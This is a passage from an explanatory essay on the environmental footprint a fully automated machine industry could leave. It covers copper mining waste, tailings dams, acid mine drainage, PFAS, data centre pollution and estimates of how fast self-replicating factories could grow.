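Organisms help cool the Earth. Plankton make shells from dissolved carbon, and the shells sink and become limestone. This is part of a longer cycle in which rain and carbon dioxide break down rocks and rivers carry the products to the sea. Haqq-Misra and Wolf write that the cycle regulates the climate over about half a million years, and that limestone would still form without life once the sea held enough dissolved minerals. The cycle is much too slow to offset the heat of an industry that grew over centuries. Removing carbon dioxide would let more waste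 heat escape, but it would not stop the heat from building up.

Reflectors would act much faster. To offset 10 watts per square metre of industrial heat, an industry would have to block about 4% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. A sunshade in space would need to cover about 5 million square kilometres, roughly one and a half times the area of India. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could block some of the sunlight with much less material. Balbi and Lingam mention both methods, along with moving the Earth further from the Sun.

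Such cooling could harm living things. An industry that offset 100 watts per square metre of its own heat this way would keep the average temperature where it is now but remove about 41% of the sunlight. Crops and forests would have to grow in much dimmer light, though the dimming would hardly affect a nuclear-powered industry.

In a review of *Novacene* for the London Review of Books, Meehan Crist also doubts that machines would need people in particular, since it is "not at all clear" that humans help to regulate the climate. She suggests that the cyborgs might keep people out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. Crist questions, too, whether life reliably regulates the climate. Lovelock and Andrew Watson devised Daisyworld to show how it might. In this computer model, dark daisies warm a cold planet and pale ones cool it as it heats up. Watson later rejected the idea that every planet with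 life must regulate its climate, and suggested that people could only have evolved on a planet where the climate happened to stay stable. If he is right, machines would have less reason to rely on organisms to regulate the climate.

Lovelock's own wording limits the argument further. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), another extract from the book, he wrote that the machines would need people and the rest of the living world to keep the Earth cool, "initially at least". He hoped organic life could enjoy a "peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the change to inorganic life, and expected that cyborg scientists might one day exhibit live humans as botanical gardens exhibit plants. On his account, machines would have a reason to protect plankton and forests until they could cool the planet themselves, which could be soon if sunshades or particles in the air turned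 out to be easy to make.

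## Waste from mining, refining and chip making

An industry can store, treat or reuse most of its solid and chemical waste, but what it leaves untreated can outlast its waste heat. If a machine industry shut down, the Earth would lose most of the extra warmth within centuries, but some abandoned mines would still be producing acid thousands of years later.

### From ore to chip

Copper is a useful metal to follow because companies mine it on a huge scale and chip makers use it for the wiring inside processors.

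At an open-pit copper mine, excavators first clear away waste rock, which holds too little metal to be worth processing. A mill grinds the ore to powder and stirs it into water with chemicals that make copper minerals cling to air bubbles. The froth that rises is a concentrate of about 25–30% copper, and nearly everything left behind becomes tailings.

A smelter then melts the concentrate and burns off its sulfur. The most common copper mineral, chalcopyrite (CuFeS₂), contains about a tonne of sulfur for every tonne of copper, enough to make two tonnes of sulfur dioxide or three tonnes of sulfuric acid. The iron ends up in slag, a glassy rock, with about two tonnes of slag for every tonne of copper. Much of the arsenic, lead, cadmium and mercury in the ore evaporates and leaves with the fumes. A refinery purifies the copper with an electric current. A chip factory plates a thin film of the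 copper onto silicon wafers, polishes off the excess and rinses the wafers.

| Step | Main byproducts | Where they usually go today |
|---|---|---|
| Digging | Waste rock, dust, acid water | Heaps beside the pit, nearby streams |
| Grinding and flotation | Tailings, leftover chemicals | Ponds behind dams |
| Smelting | Sulfur dioxide, slag, toxic dust | Acid plants, slag heaps and filters; the rest goes into the air |
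| Refining | Used acid, sludge containing gold, silver and selenium | Mostly reused or sold |
| Chip making | Metals and acid in rinse water, solvents, fluorinated chemicals and gases | Treatment plants and burners; the rest goes into sewers and the air |
| Running the chips | Nitrogen oxides and fine particles from power plants and generators | The air |

The wiring in a processor weighs far less than a gram, so chips account for hardly any of the rock mined for copper. Most of the copper goes into cables, motors, transformers and plumbing. The waste from making chips comes mainly from fuel, water and chemicals. Eric Williams and colleagues calculated in 2002 that making and using a two-gram memory chip took 1.6 kilograms of fossil fuel and 72 grams of chemicals, and that making it took 32 kilograms of water.

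### Why poorer ore means more waste

The amount of ore needed for a tonne of copper depends on the ore's grade (the share of it that is copper) and on how much of that copper the mill recovers:

ore needed = 1 ÷ (grade × recovery)

Copper mines have recovered an average of 69% of the copper in their ore over more than three decades, according to S&P Global (2026). At a grade of 1%, producing a tonne of copper therefore takes 1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.69), or about 145 tonnes of ore. To reach the ore, copper mines also removed 1.62 tonnes of waste rock for each tonne of ore in 2022, according to S&P Global.

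| For each tonne of copper | 1% ore | 0.56% ore | 0.3% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore milled (tonnes) | 145 | 259 | 483 |
| Waste rock (tonnes) | 235 | 419 | 783 |
| Total rock moved (tonnes) | 380 | 678 | 1,266 |

Many modern mills recover more than 69%. At 90% recovery, the mill would need 111 tonnes of the richer ore or 370 tonnes of the poorer, but the poorer ore would still produce more than three times as much waste.

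The middle column is the world average for 2023. AME, a mining consultancy, finds that the average grade fell from 0.75% in 2005 to 0.56% in 2023, because some of the largest old mines reached poorer ore and new mines opened on low-grade deposits. Each tonne of copper therefore took about a third more ore in 2023 than in 2005. AME expects the average to stay around 0.56% for the next five years.

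Arndt and Philibert (2025) think that worries about falling ore grades may be overstated. They write that better technology has let miners work poorer deposits without using much more energy, and that known copper reserves have kept growing. But waste can still increase, because more efficient machinery still has to move the extra rock. Miners can avoid moving the rock by pumping acid into the ore underground and bringing up the dissolved copper, but this can pollute groundwater.

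An industry that grew for long enough might use up its ores. Ordinary rock contains roughly 0.005% copper, so at the same recovery rate, producing a tonne of copper would take about 29,000 tonnes of rock. Recycling would probably make more sense long before that point.

### Tailings and their dams

Mines produce about 13 billion tonnes of tailings a year, according to *Tailings storage facilities, failures and disaster risk* (Hudson-Edwards, Kemp and colleagues, 2024). That is about an eighth of the mass of all the materials people extract. Other estimates vary widely. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction cites a range of 8.85 to 14.4 billion tonnes, while *A quiet revolution is unfolding in the mining sector* gives a figure of just over seven billion.

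The amount in storage is also uncertain. UNDRR counts about 8,500 tailings facilities but considers their total volume unknown. Cartwright (2026) puts the stock at about 282 billion tonnes. S&P Global calculated 131 billion tonnes, nearly enough to fill Lake Geneva, but included only the years 1991 to 2025 and the mines in its database. Copper mines produced 69% of that amount.

Most tailings are a slurry, and the dams that hold them can fail because of earthquakes, heavy rain or weak foundations. If water pressure pushes the grains of waste apart, the waste *liquefies* and suddenly flows like a liquid. In 2019 a dam at Brumadinho in Brazil released 11.7 million cubic metres of tailings, burying nearby villages and killing 272 people.

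Hudson-Edwards and colleagues count 257 failures since 1915, which released about 250 million cubic metres of tailings and killed an estimated 2,650 people. The volume released is about a thousandth of that now in storage, if Cartwright's figure is right. They also find that failures have become larger and more severe since 2000, as miners have turned to bigger, poorer deposits that produce more waste.

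Tailings dams have not become noticeably more reliable. *No reduction in tailings dam failures over the past two decades* gives figures from the watchdog World Mine Tailings Failures, which counted 0.09 significant failures per billion tonnes of mine production in both the 2000s and the 2010s. If that rate held, an industry that mined ten times as much would have ten times as many failures.

### How mines make acid

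Acid mine drainage begins when air and water reach pyrite, the iron sulfide that gives Iron Mountain its acid. *Factors controlling acid mine drainage formation*, from the US Office of Surface Mining, sets out four reactions. In the first, pyrite reacts with oxygen and water to form dissolved iron, sulfate and acid (H⁺):

2FeS₂ + 7O₂ + 2H₂O → 2Fe²⁺ + 4SO₄²⁻ + 4H⁺

More oxygen then converts this iron from its ferrous form (Fe²⁺) to its ferric form (Fe³⁺):

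4Fe²⁺ + O₂ + 4H⁺ → 4Fe³⁺ + 2H₂O

Unless the water is very acidic, some of the ferric iron settles out as an orange-yellow sludge, which miners call yellowboy, and releases more acid:

4Fe³⁺ + 12H₂O → 4Fe(OH)₃ + 12H⁺

Below a pH of about 3.5, the ferric iron stays in the water. There it attacks fresh pyrite without needing any oxygen:

FeS₂ + 14Fe³⁺ + 8H₂O → 15Fe²⁺ + 2SO₄²⁻ + 16H⁺

This returns the iron to its ferrous form. Oxygen can then convert it to ferric iron again, and the cycle repeats until the pyrite runs out.

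The conversion to ferric iron limits the speed of the whole process. It is slow without microbes, but the bacterium *Acidithiobacillus ferrooxidans*, which lives on the energy from this reaction, can make it hundreds to a million times faster. The bacterium does best at pH 2 to 3 and contributes little above about pH 6, so once the water has turned acidic, it speeds up the production of more acid. On a planet without microbes, old mines would release their acid much more slowly.

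Ferric iron also dissolves other sulfide minerals, such as zinc sulfide:

ZnS + 2Fe³⁺ → Zn²⁺ + S + 2Fe²⁺

Copper and cadmium enter the water in similar ways and tend to stay dissolved while it is acidic.

According to *Socio-Environmental Risks Linked with Mine Tailings Chemical Composition*, a molecule of pyrite can yield two molecules of sulfuric acid. A tonne of pyrite therefore makes about 1.6 tonnes of acid, which takes about 1.7 tonnes of limestone to neutralise. Some deposits contain enough limestone to neutralise their own acid, but the limestone often dissolves too slowly to keep up. The reactions happen on mineral surfaces, so milling pyrite into finer grains can make it much more reactive. Water has to carry the acid away, so a mine in a very dry desert may leak little of it.

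The most acidic water known comes from inside Iron Mountain. Nordstrom, Alpers and colleagues (2000), in *Negative pH and extremely acidic mine waters from Iron Mountain, California*, measured a pH as low as −3.6 in the Richmond Mine. Hydrogen ions there are about 40,000 times as active as in the pH 1 water that now flows through one of the site's pipes. Evaporation had concentrated the acid until it held up to 200 grams of dissolved metal per litre. Ordinary pH meters are not designed for such readings, and glass electrodes respond very unevenly below pH 0.5, so the team had to recalibrate theirs.

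Acid drainage lasts much longer at some mines than at others. At surface coal mines, models and a few field sites suggest that acid production peaks 5 to 10 years after mining and declines over the next 20 to 40 years. Iron Mountain's drainage, by contrast, will continue for about 3,000 years at current weathering rates, according to Nordstrom and Alpers (1999), in *Negative pH, efflorescent mineralogy, and consequences for environmental restoration*. Miners removed only about 3.5 million of the deposit's 11.5 million tons, and air and water can still reach much of the rest.

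Blocking the mine's entrance might not be a permanent solution. Nordstrom and Alpers calculated that water flooding the mine would dissolve the acid salts on its walls and form a pool of 600,000 cubic metres at pH 1 or below. If the plug leaked, the stream would receive much the same water as before.

Acid mine drainage pollutes tens of thousands of kilometres of streams worldwide, according to *Metabolic diversity of Ferrovaceae and potential contributions to iron oxidation*. Once the water has left the mine, iron-oxidising bacteria can help clean it by turning dissolved iron into a solid that settles out, and some low-cost treatment systems rely on them.

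### Rivers and soils

Macklin, Thomas and colleagues (2023) made the first global estimate of how far metals from mines contaminate rivers in *Impacts of metal mining on river systems*. They mapped 22,609 active and 159,735 abandoned metal mines, together with 11,587 tailings facilities, and used a model to estimate how far downstream of each mine the sediment would exceed official guidelines for intervention. The distance was about 10 kilometres for copper, 9 for lead, 7 for zinc and 46 for arsenic. The team checked the model against 15 river basins in Britain, Romania and Bulgaria.

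By these estimates, mining has contaminated about 480,000 kilometres of river channel, roughly 1% of the world's river length, and 164,000 square kilometres of floodplain, roughly 0.1% of the world's land. About 23 million people and 5.7 million cattle, sheep and goats live on these floodplains. Only about 320,000 people live on floodplains affected by dam failures, which suggests that slow leaks expose far more people than collapses do.

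The 23 million people live on contaminated land, but the study did not measure how many had become ill. The figure is probably too low, because records from China, India and Russia are incomplete and the study leaves out much small-scale mining. Abandoned mines account for about two-thirds of the contaminated floodplain. More than 90% of the metal travels attached to sediment, usually 10 to 100 kilometres, and then stays on the riverbed or floodplain for 100 to 10,000 years. Floods can pick it up again, and in Western Europe and the United States this old sediment is now the main source of metals in rivers.

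Soil contamination covers a much larger area, though much of it is natural. In *Global soil pollution by toxic metals threatens agriculture and human health*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2025) gathered measurements of arsenic, cadmium, cobalt, chromium, copper, nickel and lead at 796,084 places from 1,493 regional studies. They left out studies of known contaminated sites, which would have raised the average. They then trained a machine-learning model that uses climate, geology, terrain and economic activity to predict where soils exceed safety limits, on a grid of squares 10 kilometres across.

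The model estimates that 14–17% of the world's cropland exceeds the agricultural limit for at least one of the seven metals. Cadmium exceeds its limit most often, on 9% of cropland. Between 0.9 and 1.4 billion people live in areas where the risk to health or ecosystems is high. But the limits are meant to protect people over the long term, and the 242 million hectares that exceed them are still farmed. Metals above these limits may reduce yields or make rice unsafe to eat, but they seldom leave the ground bare.

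Hou and colleagues do not give the share of this pollution that comes from industry. Warm, wet climates also release metals from bedrock, and plants draw them up into the topsoil. Measures of mining were the best economic predictors. In areas with a lot of mining and irrigation from surface water, 36% of soils exceeded the agricultural limits, more than twice the world average. The model is least certain in Africa, northern Russia and central India, where samples are sparse. It also cannot show how much metal crops absorb, which depends on the chemistry of the soil.

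### A mining track on the sea floor

Parts of the deep Pacific seabed are covered with nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, cobalt and other metals. In March 1979 the Ocean Minerals Company tested a nodule collector there at a depth of about 4,700 metres. The vehicle drove for four days on two large screws, raking up nodules and disturbing about 0.4 square kilometres. *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* (Jones, Arias and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 survey by remotely operated vehicle to compare the tracks with untouched seabed about two kilometres away.

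After 44 years, the tracks looked almost the same as they did in film from 1979. Sediment settles there at 1.5 to 11 millimetres per thousand years, so a furrow half a metre deep would take at least 45,000 years to fill.

Some organisms had returned. Worms, small crustaceans and molluscs in the sediment were nearly as numerous as in the untouched area, and so were microbes. Xenophyophores, single-celled organisms that grew to more than 5 centimetres across, had colonised even badly disturbed parts of the tracks. Larger animals had recovered much less, with fewer than 0.1 per square metre in the raked strip compared with 0.33 in the untouched area. The only two large sponges in the strip were growing on nodules that the collector had missed.

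The sediment cloud that the vehicle stirred up seems to have done less lasting damage. Nodules lay in normal numbers beside the tracks, and large animals were more common there than in the untouched area.

The small animals may have recovered less than it appears. The researchers could place their sediment cores only to within about five metres, so some of the "disturbed" samples probably came from beside the track. Eleven of the 13 contained nodules, whereas a commercial machine would try to collect nearly all of them. Nodules grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so animals that need a hard surface would have nothing to return to. A commercial operation could mine about 400 square kilometres a year, a thousand times the area of the test. However, modern collectors run on tracks like a tank's and should leave shallower furrows.

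### Chip factories

Chip factories release much less material than mines, but some of it, including PFAS, lasts far longer in the environment. PFAS are a large family of chemicals built around carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in chemistry. Chip makers use PFAS in the light-sensitive coatings that pattern wafers, in cooling fluids, and in the seals and linings of pipes that carry strong acids. The strong bonds help these parts resist acid, but they also prevent bacteria and sunlight from breaking down many PFAS.

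Some PFAS bind to proteins in the blood and stay in the body for years. Researchers have linked them to some cancers, higher cholesterol and weaker responses to vaccines. In 2024 the United States set a limit of 4 parts per trillion in drinking water for each of the two best-studied compounds, PFOA and PFOS. Rain carries traces of PFAS even in Tibet and Antarctica, mostly from sources other than chip making. These doses are far too low to kill people outright, and they don't affect finished machines.

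Fluorinated gases cause harm by warming the planet. Chip factories use them to etch silicon and to clean the chambers used for depositing thin films. A plasma (a gas with an electric current running through it) breaks the molecules apart, and the freed fluorine removes silicon. Some of the gas passes through unused. Burners or further plasmas can destroy most of it before it reaches the air, but this takes energy and equipment that aren't needed to make the chips.

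Carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄) is the longest-lasting of these gases, surviving in the air for about 50,000 years. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the Earth as much as about 7,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Chip factories and aluminium smelters together release most of the roughly 14,000 tonnes that enter the air each year. To trap an extra 3.7 watts per square metre, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide, the air would need around 37 parts per billion of it:

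37 × 10⁻⁹ × 1.78 × 10²⁰ moles of air × 0.088 kg per mole ≈ 5.8 × 10¹¹ kg

That is 580 million tonnes, or about 40,000 years of present emissions. An industry a hundred times larger, emitting the gas at the same rate for its size, would release that much in about 400 years. Its waste heat would add the same 3.7 watts per square metre from the start. Unlike the heat, the gas would keep warming the Earth for tens of thousands of years after the industry stopped. The calculation slightly overstates the effect, because each extra tonne traps less heat as the gas builds up.

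In 1981 a chip maker in San Jose, California, found that solvent leaking from its underground tank had reached a drinking-water well. Investigators later found similar leaks across Silicon Valley, and Santa Clara County now has more Superfund sites than any other US county. Trichloroethylene, one of the most common solvents there, causes cancer and can remain in groundwater for decades, but it spreads slowly, and its plumes are usually no more than a few kilometres long.

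### Air pollution from data centres

Data centres pollute the air mostly through the power plants that supply them. They also keep diesel generators for power cuts, and some now run their own gas turbines because they cannot get a grid connection quickly enough. Burning these fuels produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone. It also produces particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which can pass through the lungs into the blood and contribute to heart attacks and strokes.

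Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and colleagues first released the best-known estimate of the harm in late 2024. They combined forecasts of electricity demand with a simplified air-quality model from the US Environmental Protection Agency. They found that US data centres could cause about 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms in 2030, with a total health cost of more than $20 billion. Most of that cost comes from the deaths, because US agencies value avoiding each one at around $13 million.

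The number of deaths would fall roughly in proportion if data centres used less electricity than forecast, or got more of it from solar and wind power. Critics have also questioned how much harm the backup generators do. Ren's team assumed that generators in northern Virginia emit a tenth of what their permits allow, and Virginia's legislative auditors concluded that they add only a little to the region's pollution. Even 1,300 deaths would be about 1% of the roughly 100,000 that researchers attribute to fine particles in the United States each year.

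Gas turbines beside a data centre have caused sharper disputes. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI powered its Colossus computers partly with turbines that it first ran without air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in 2025 and estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Tests for the city that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but the law center objected that ozone was not among them. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, using satellite data, reported that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen by 79%. Average levels, which usually matter more for long-term health, may have risen much less. The county later issued a permit for 15 turbines.

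### Which wastes stay and which spread

The most lethal wastes tend to stay near their source, and those that spread worldwide arrive in very small doses.

| Waste | How it travels | Usual reach | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste rock, tailings | Dam failures, wind, floods | A few kilometres; large spills go much further | Permanently |
| Acid water | Streams | Until other water or limestone neutralises it | Decades to thousands of years at the source |
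| Copper, lead, zinc | River sediment | 10–100 km | 100–10,000 years on floodplains |
| Sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, fine particles | Air | Up to about 1,000 km | Days to weeks |
| Mercury | Air, then fish | Worldwide | Months in air, centuries in soil and sea |
| PFAS | Water, air, food | Worldwide | No natural breakdown for many types |
| Carbon tetrafluoride | Air | Worldwide | About 50,000 years |

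Dilution in the ocean greatly limits how widely most metals can cause harm. The US guideline for long-term exposure of sea life to copper is about 3 micrograms per litre. Bringing the whole ocean up to that level would take about 4 billion tonnes of dissolved copper, at least twice as much as all known deposits contain. However, waste from a single mine can still raise copper above the guideline in a nearby bay.

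Mercury is an exception because people and birds can receive harmful doses far from any smelter. It travels as a gas and then builds up in food chains. Bacteria in water convert some of it to methylmercury, which animals absorb faster than they can excrete it. Each predator takes in the mercury from everything it eats, so the concentration in a large fish can be a million times that in the surrounding water.

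Other metals can also travel by air, attached to fine dust. Hou and colleagues cite Greenland ice cores that contain a pulse of metal pollution from Greek and Roman mining and smelting. The metals travelled that far, but crops and animals across the hemisphere survived.

### Would machines pollute less or more?

Tailings could become a source of metal for an industry with cheap energy. At 69% recovery, the tailings from 1% ore still contain about 0.3% copper, as much as some ores companies now mine. Tailings also need little further grinding, which saves energy because crushing and grinding can take up to 60% of a mine's electricity, S&P Global estimates. Hindustan Zinc is spending $438 million on a plant that will process 10 million tonnes of tailings a year, according to *A quiet revolution is unfolding in the mining sector*.

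However, some of the leftover copper is locked inside other minerals, and tailings vary so much within a single pond that it is hard to design a process for them. Reprocessing also barely reduces their volume, since removing the last 0.3% of copper from a tonne of tailings leaves 997 kilograms. Reprocessing does more good if it also removes the pyrite, because what remains can then produce little acid. The same article describes a plan to rework pyrite tailings at Mount Isa, Australia, as a source of sulfur.

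Making a tonne of pure silicon produces several tonnes of silicon tetrachloride, which reacts with damp air to form hydrochloric acid. In the 2000s some Chinese factories dumped this waste on nearby land. Most factories now convert it back into the gas from which they make silicon, because this saves energy and chlorine. A machine industry would have the same reason to recycle it.

It would also want to keep waste away from its own equipment. Acid water dissolves steel and concrete, dust wears out bearings, and sulfur gases corrode servers. On 13 August 2026, a tailings dam collapsed near Brits, South Africa, and the sludge knocked out power lines, swept away vehicles and cut off access to nearby mine shafts (Stoddard, 2026, *Mining sludge surge triggers power cuts and contamination fears*).

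Protecting equipment does not always require cutting emissions. In 1972 a nickel and copper smelter at Sudbury, Canada, opened a chimney 381 metres tall. The air in the town improved, but the sulfur fell as acid rain over a much larger area. Machines could also build tall chimneys, or put their smelters downwind of their data centres.

Companies already choose cheaper disposal where the rules allow it. At Grasberg in Indonesia, one of the world's largest copper and gold mines, the operator has sent more than 200,000 tonnes of tailings a day down a river, because steep slopes, earthquakes and heavy rain make a dam difficult to build. Without health limits, an industry might dump tailings in rivers wherever it had no equipment downstream.

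An industry that did not feed people would also lose one of the main uses for its captured sulfur, because more than half of the world's sulfuric acid goes into making fertiliser. Smelters would still need some acid to dissolve metals from ore, but they might release the rest of their sulfur dioxide if that cost less than storing it.

Cheap energy could also add to the waste by making poorer ores worth mining. Going from 1% to 0.3% ore more than triples the rock moved for each tonne of copper. Reprocessing tailings would have to replace a lot of new mining to offset that increase.

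Protecting equipment would do least to limit mercury, PFAS and carbon tetrafluoride, the wastes that spread over the whole planet. At the levels found outdoors, none of them noticeably damages finished machines, so an industry indifferent to life would capture them only to reuse them or to limit warming.

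## How much of the living world would be lost as industry grows

Industry at its present size is already driving species to extinction, and an industry a few thousand times larger could evaporate the oceans. The damage at the sizes in between would depend a lot on where the energy came from and how long the industry kept running. In this table, the largest industry uses as much energy as the sunlight the Earth absorbs:

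| Size, compared with today | Energy use (terawatts) | Heat (W/m²) | Material extracted each year (tonnes) | Depth of that material over all land | Tailings each year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19 | 0.04 | 100 billion | 0.25 mm | 13 billion |
| 10 times | 190 | 0.4 | 1 trillion | 2.5 mm | 130 billion |
| 1,000 times | 19,000 | 37 | 100 trillion | 25 cm | 13 trillion |
| 6,400 times | 123,000 | 242 | 640 trillion | 1.6 m | 83 trillion |

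The larger figures are simply multiples of today's. The heat column also assumes that all the energy is new to the Earth's surface, as nuclear energy is.

At the two largest sizes, industry could not run for long on its present fuels. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that an industry a thousand times today's size would use up all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium in little more than a year. It would need fusion, sunlight beamed down from space, or solar panels over about four-fifths of the planet, including the sea.

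### How quickly industry could double

The largest industry in the table is about 6,400 times the size of today's, which is only 12 to 13 doublings away. Balbi and Lingam estimate that energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, so each doubling has taken around 35 years. Factories that needed no human workers could double much faster, because they could build the machines that run them.

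In *The Industrial Explosion*, a study for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. They think very small machines might eventually do so in days or weeks.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated a rate from US government records of what each industry buys from the others. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), nobody consumes anything, so everything an industry makes goes to one of three uses:

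output = materials for other industries + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

Here g is the annual growth rate, and the calculation finds the highest rate that every industry can sustain at once. The doubling time in years is 0.69 ÷ g. For example, if an economy's equipment were worth two years of its output, minus the cost of materials and repairs, g would be 0.5 and the economy would double in 1.4 years.

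Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.85 per year if labour is free and factories run day and night, as in wartime. Including the robots and computers needed to replace workers lowers the rate to 0.79, costlier mining and energy lower it to 0.70, and delays in construction and delivery lower it to 0.59, which is a doubling time of 1.2 years. Factories that never stopped at all could double in nine months. If people consumed part of the output, the doubling times would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 years and from nine months to 1.2 years.

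The allowance for energy looks too small. In the same post, replacing all fossil fuels with nuclear power, or with solar power and batteries, lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45–0.50, before any delays. A later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), puts the doubling time of an economy without fossil fuels closer to two years than one. The first doublings would also be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

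In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a lighter solar panel from thin plastic film that needs to last only a year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, such panels would generate as much energy as was used to make them in about ten days. Once the factories are counted, the power supply could double every ten days to a month. This limit applies only to energy and assumes a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder accepts that chips and robots, which have longer supply chains, might slow growth in the rest of the economy.

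| Doubling time | Today to 10 times | 10 to 1,000 times | 1,000 to 6,400 times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 116 years | 233 years | 94 years | 440 years |
| 2.2 years | 7 years | 15 years | 6 years | 28 years |
| 1.2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 3 years | 15 years |
| 1 month | 3 months | 7 months | 3 months | 13 months |

The starting size of a machine industry matters much less than its doubling time. An industry that began at a hundredth of today's size would need fewer than seven extra doublings, which would take about eight years at 1.2 years each. The economist Wim Naudé reaches similar totals in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), which puts the thermodynamic limit to growth less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after the invention of an artificial superintelligence.

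Binder's method finds the fastest growth that the production data allow, so it is not a forecast. According to a note published with Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Some tasks might also not be automated. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That would be enough to reach ten times today's size, but reaching a thousand times would be possible only if people were needed for no more than one task in a thousand.

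Another weakness is that Binder estimates the effect of poorer ores only for economies up to ten times today's, so the larger sizes are well beyond the evidence. One industry, solar power, has grown similarly. Its worldwide capacity has doubled about 11 times since 2000, roughly once every two years. But it started from almost nothing, and the rest of the economy supplied its steel, glass and workers.

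Fast growth leaves less time for waste to build up. An industry that doubled every 1.2 years would reach ten times today's size after extracting as much material as people now extract in 16 years. If it doubled every 35 years, it would extract 450 years' worth. The lasting damage from a fast expansion would therefore depend mostly on how long the industry kept running after it stopped growing.

### Why damage would not keep pace with output

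An industry a thousand times larger would release only ten times as much sulfur dioxide if it cut emissions per tonne of metal by 99%. It could also move less rock, because metals last. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, according to an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

Covering all the world's land with Binder's solar design, for example, would supply about 6,000 terawatts, more than 300 times present energy use. The equipment would contain 5.3 billion tonnes of copper. Mining that copper, at 200 tonnes of rock per tonne, would move about a trillion tonnes of rock, only ten years' worth of extraction at today's rate.

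Scarcity would force such an industry to recycle. By the figures in Binder's post, the system would use up all 1.5 billion tonnes of known copper resources once panels covered about 28% of the land, though Binder writes in the same post that copper would run short only after they covered most of it. The panels also contain about 2.4 grams of lead per square metre of land. If the industry left each year's worn-out film to crumble where it lay, the lead in the top 10 centimetres of soil would rise by nearly 20 milligrams per kilogram a year, roughly the amount clean soil contains naturally. But there is only enough lead in known reserves to make panels for about a quarter of the land, so a larger industry would have to collect the old film.

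Choosing the right sites would also limit the loss. Solar panels supplying ten times the world's present energy use would cover about 3% of its land, or half the area of the Sahara.

Other effects make damage rise faster than output. Water holds about a fifth less oxygen at 25 °C than at 15 °C, while a typical fish needs roughly twice as much at the higher temperature. The ratio of oxygen supply to need therefore falls to about 40% of its value at 15 °C, and copper from a mine upstream can reduce it further by damaging the gills. Fish that could survive either the heat or the copper alone might die when exposed to both.

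Damage can also stay hidden until it passes a threshold, as happened in the Great Oxidation about 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, split water to get its hydrogen and release the oxygen as waste. They may have done this for hundreds of millions of years while dissolved iron and volcanic gases absorbed nearly all the oxygen. During that time, the air held less than a hundred-thousandth of the oxygen it has now. When cyanobacteria began to produce oxygen faster than the iron and gases could remove it, oxygen built up in the air. It probably destroyed much of the methane that had kept the Earth warm, which may have helped cause a series of ice ages.

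Cyanobacteria transformed the whole planet's atmosphere with the oxygen they released as waste. They could tolerate it, as machines could tolerate much of their own waste, but it was poisonous to many other microbes. Nobody knows how many kinds died out, because microbes leave few fossils that researchers can tell apart. Some survived, and their descendants still live without oxygen in mud, animal guts and deep rock.

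Carbon dioxide could pass a similar threshold. Land and sea now absorb about half of what people emit. According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), the latest annual assessment of the Earth's condition raises the possibility that models overestimate how resilient the land's absorption is.

### Damage from industry at its present size

The Potsdam Institute's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) compares nine features of the Earth with limits that its researchers consider safe. These *planetary boundaries* are based largely on conditions over the past 11,700 years, when farming and cities developed. People have crossed seven of them. Sangomla reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) that four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, nutrient pollution, and synthetic chemicals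 and other new substances. The other three, changes to land, fresh water and ocean acidity, are at lower risk. The ozone layer and the amount of fine particles in the air remain within their limits worldwide.

Tropical coral reefs are among the first ecosystems to fail. Between January 2023 and September 2025, about 84% of the world's reef area became hot enough for corals to bleach, or expel the algae that feed them. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (2025) finds critical losses of ecosystem function on more than half of the world's land.

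More than 100 of every million species go extinct each year, at least ten times the planetary boundary, according to Wong Hearing (2026). That is about 1% of species per century. If this rate continued, 80% of species would be gone in about 16,000 years. If extinctions rose in proportion to industry, the same loss would take about 1,600 years with industry at ten times today's size and about 16 years at a thousand times.

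Much of the present damage comes from farming, which clears land, spreads fertiliser and uses most of the fresh water that people take. A machine industry would not need to farm, so multiplying today's losses by its size would include damage it might not cause. Earth has already crossed seven planetary boundaries and still supports eight billion people, so crossing one does not mean that an ecosystem will collapse straight away.

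### Ten times the present industry

If industry grew to ten times its present size, its choice of fuel would matter more than anything else. With solar or nuclear power, its heat would warm the Earth by only 0.2–0.3 °C, and its mines would do more harm. Macklin and colleagues found that mining has contaminated about 1% of the world's river length, so ten times as many mines of the same kind might contaminate about 10%. Fisheries and crops downstream would fail first, but most rivers would still have fish.

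If the industry burned fossil fuels instead, it would release about 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year and use up the world's supply in around 50 years. Most of the fuel would have to be coal, since oil would run short once the world had about twice as much equipment and buildings as today, according to Binder's appendix. Binder rejects coal because of the climate, but an industry run without regard for life might use it, especially since fossil fuels would let it grow faster. Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues estimated in 2016 that releasing 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon would warm the Earth by 6.4–9.5 °C.

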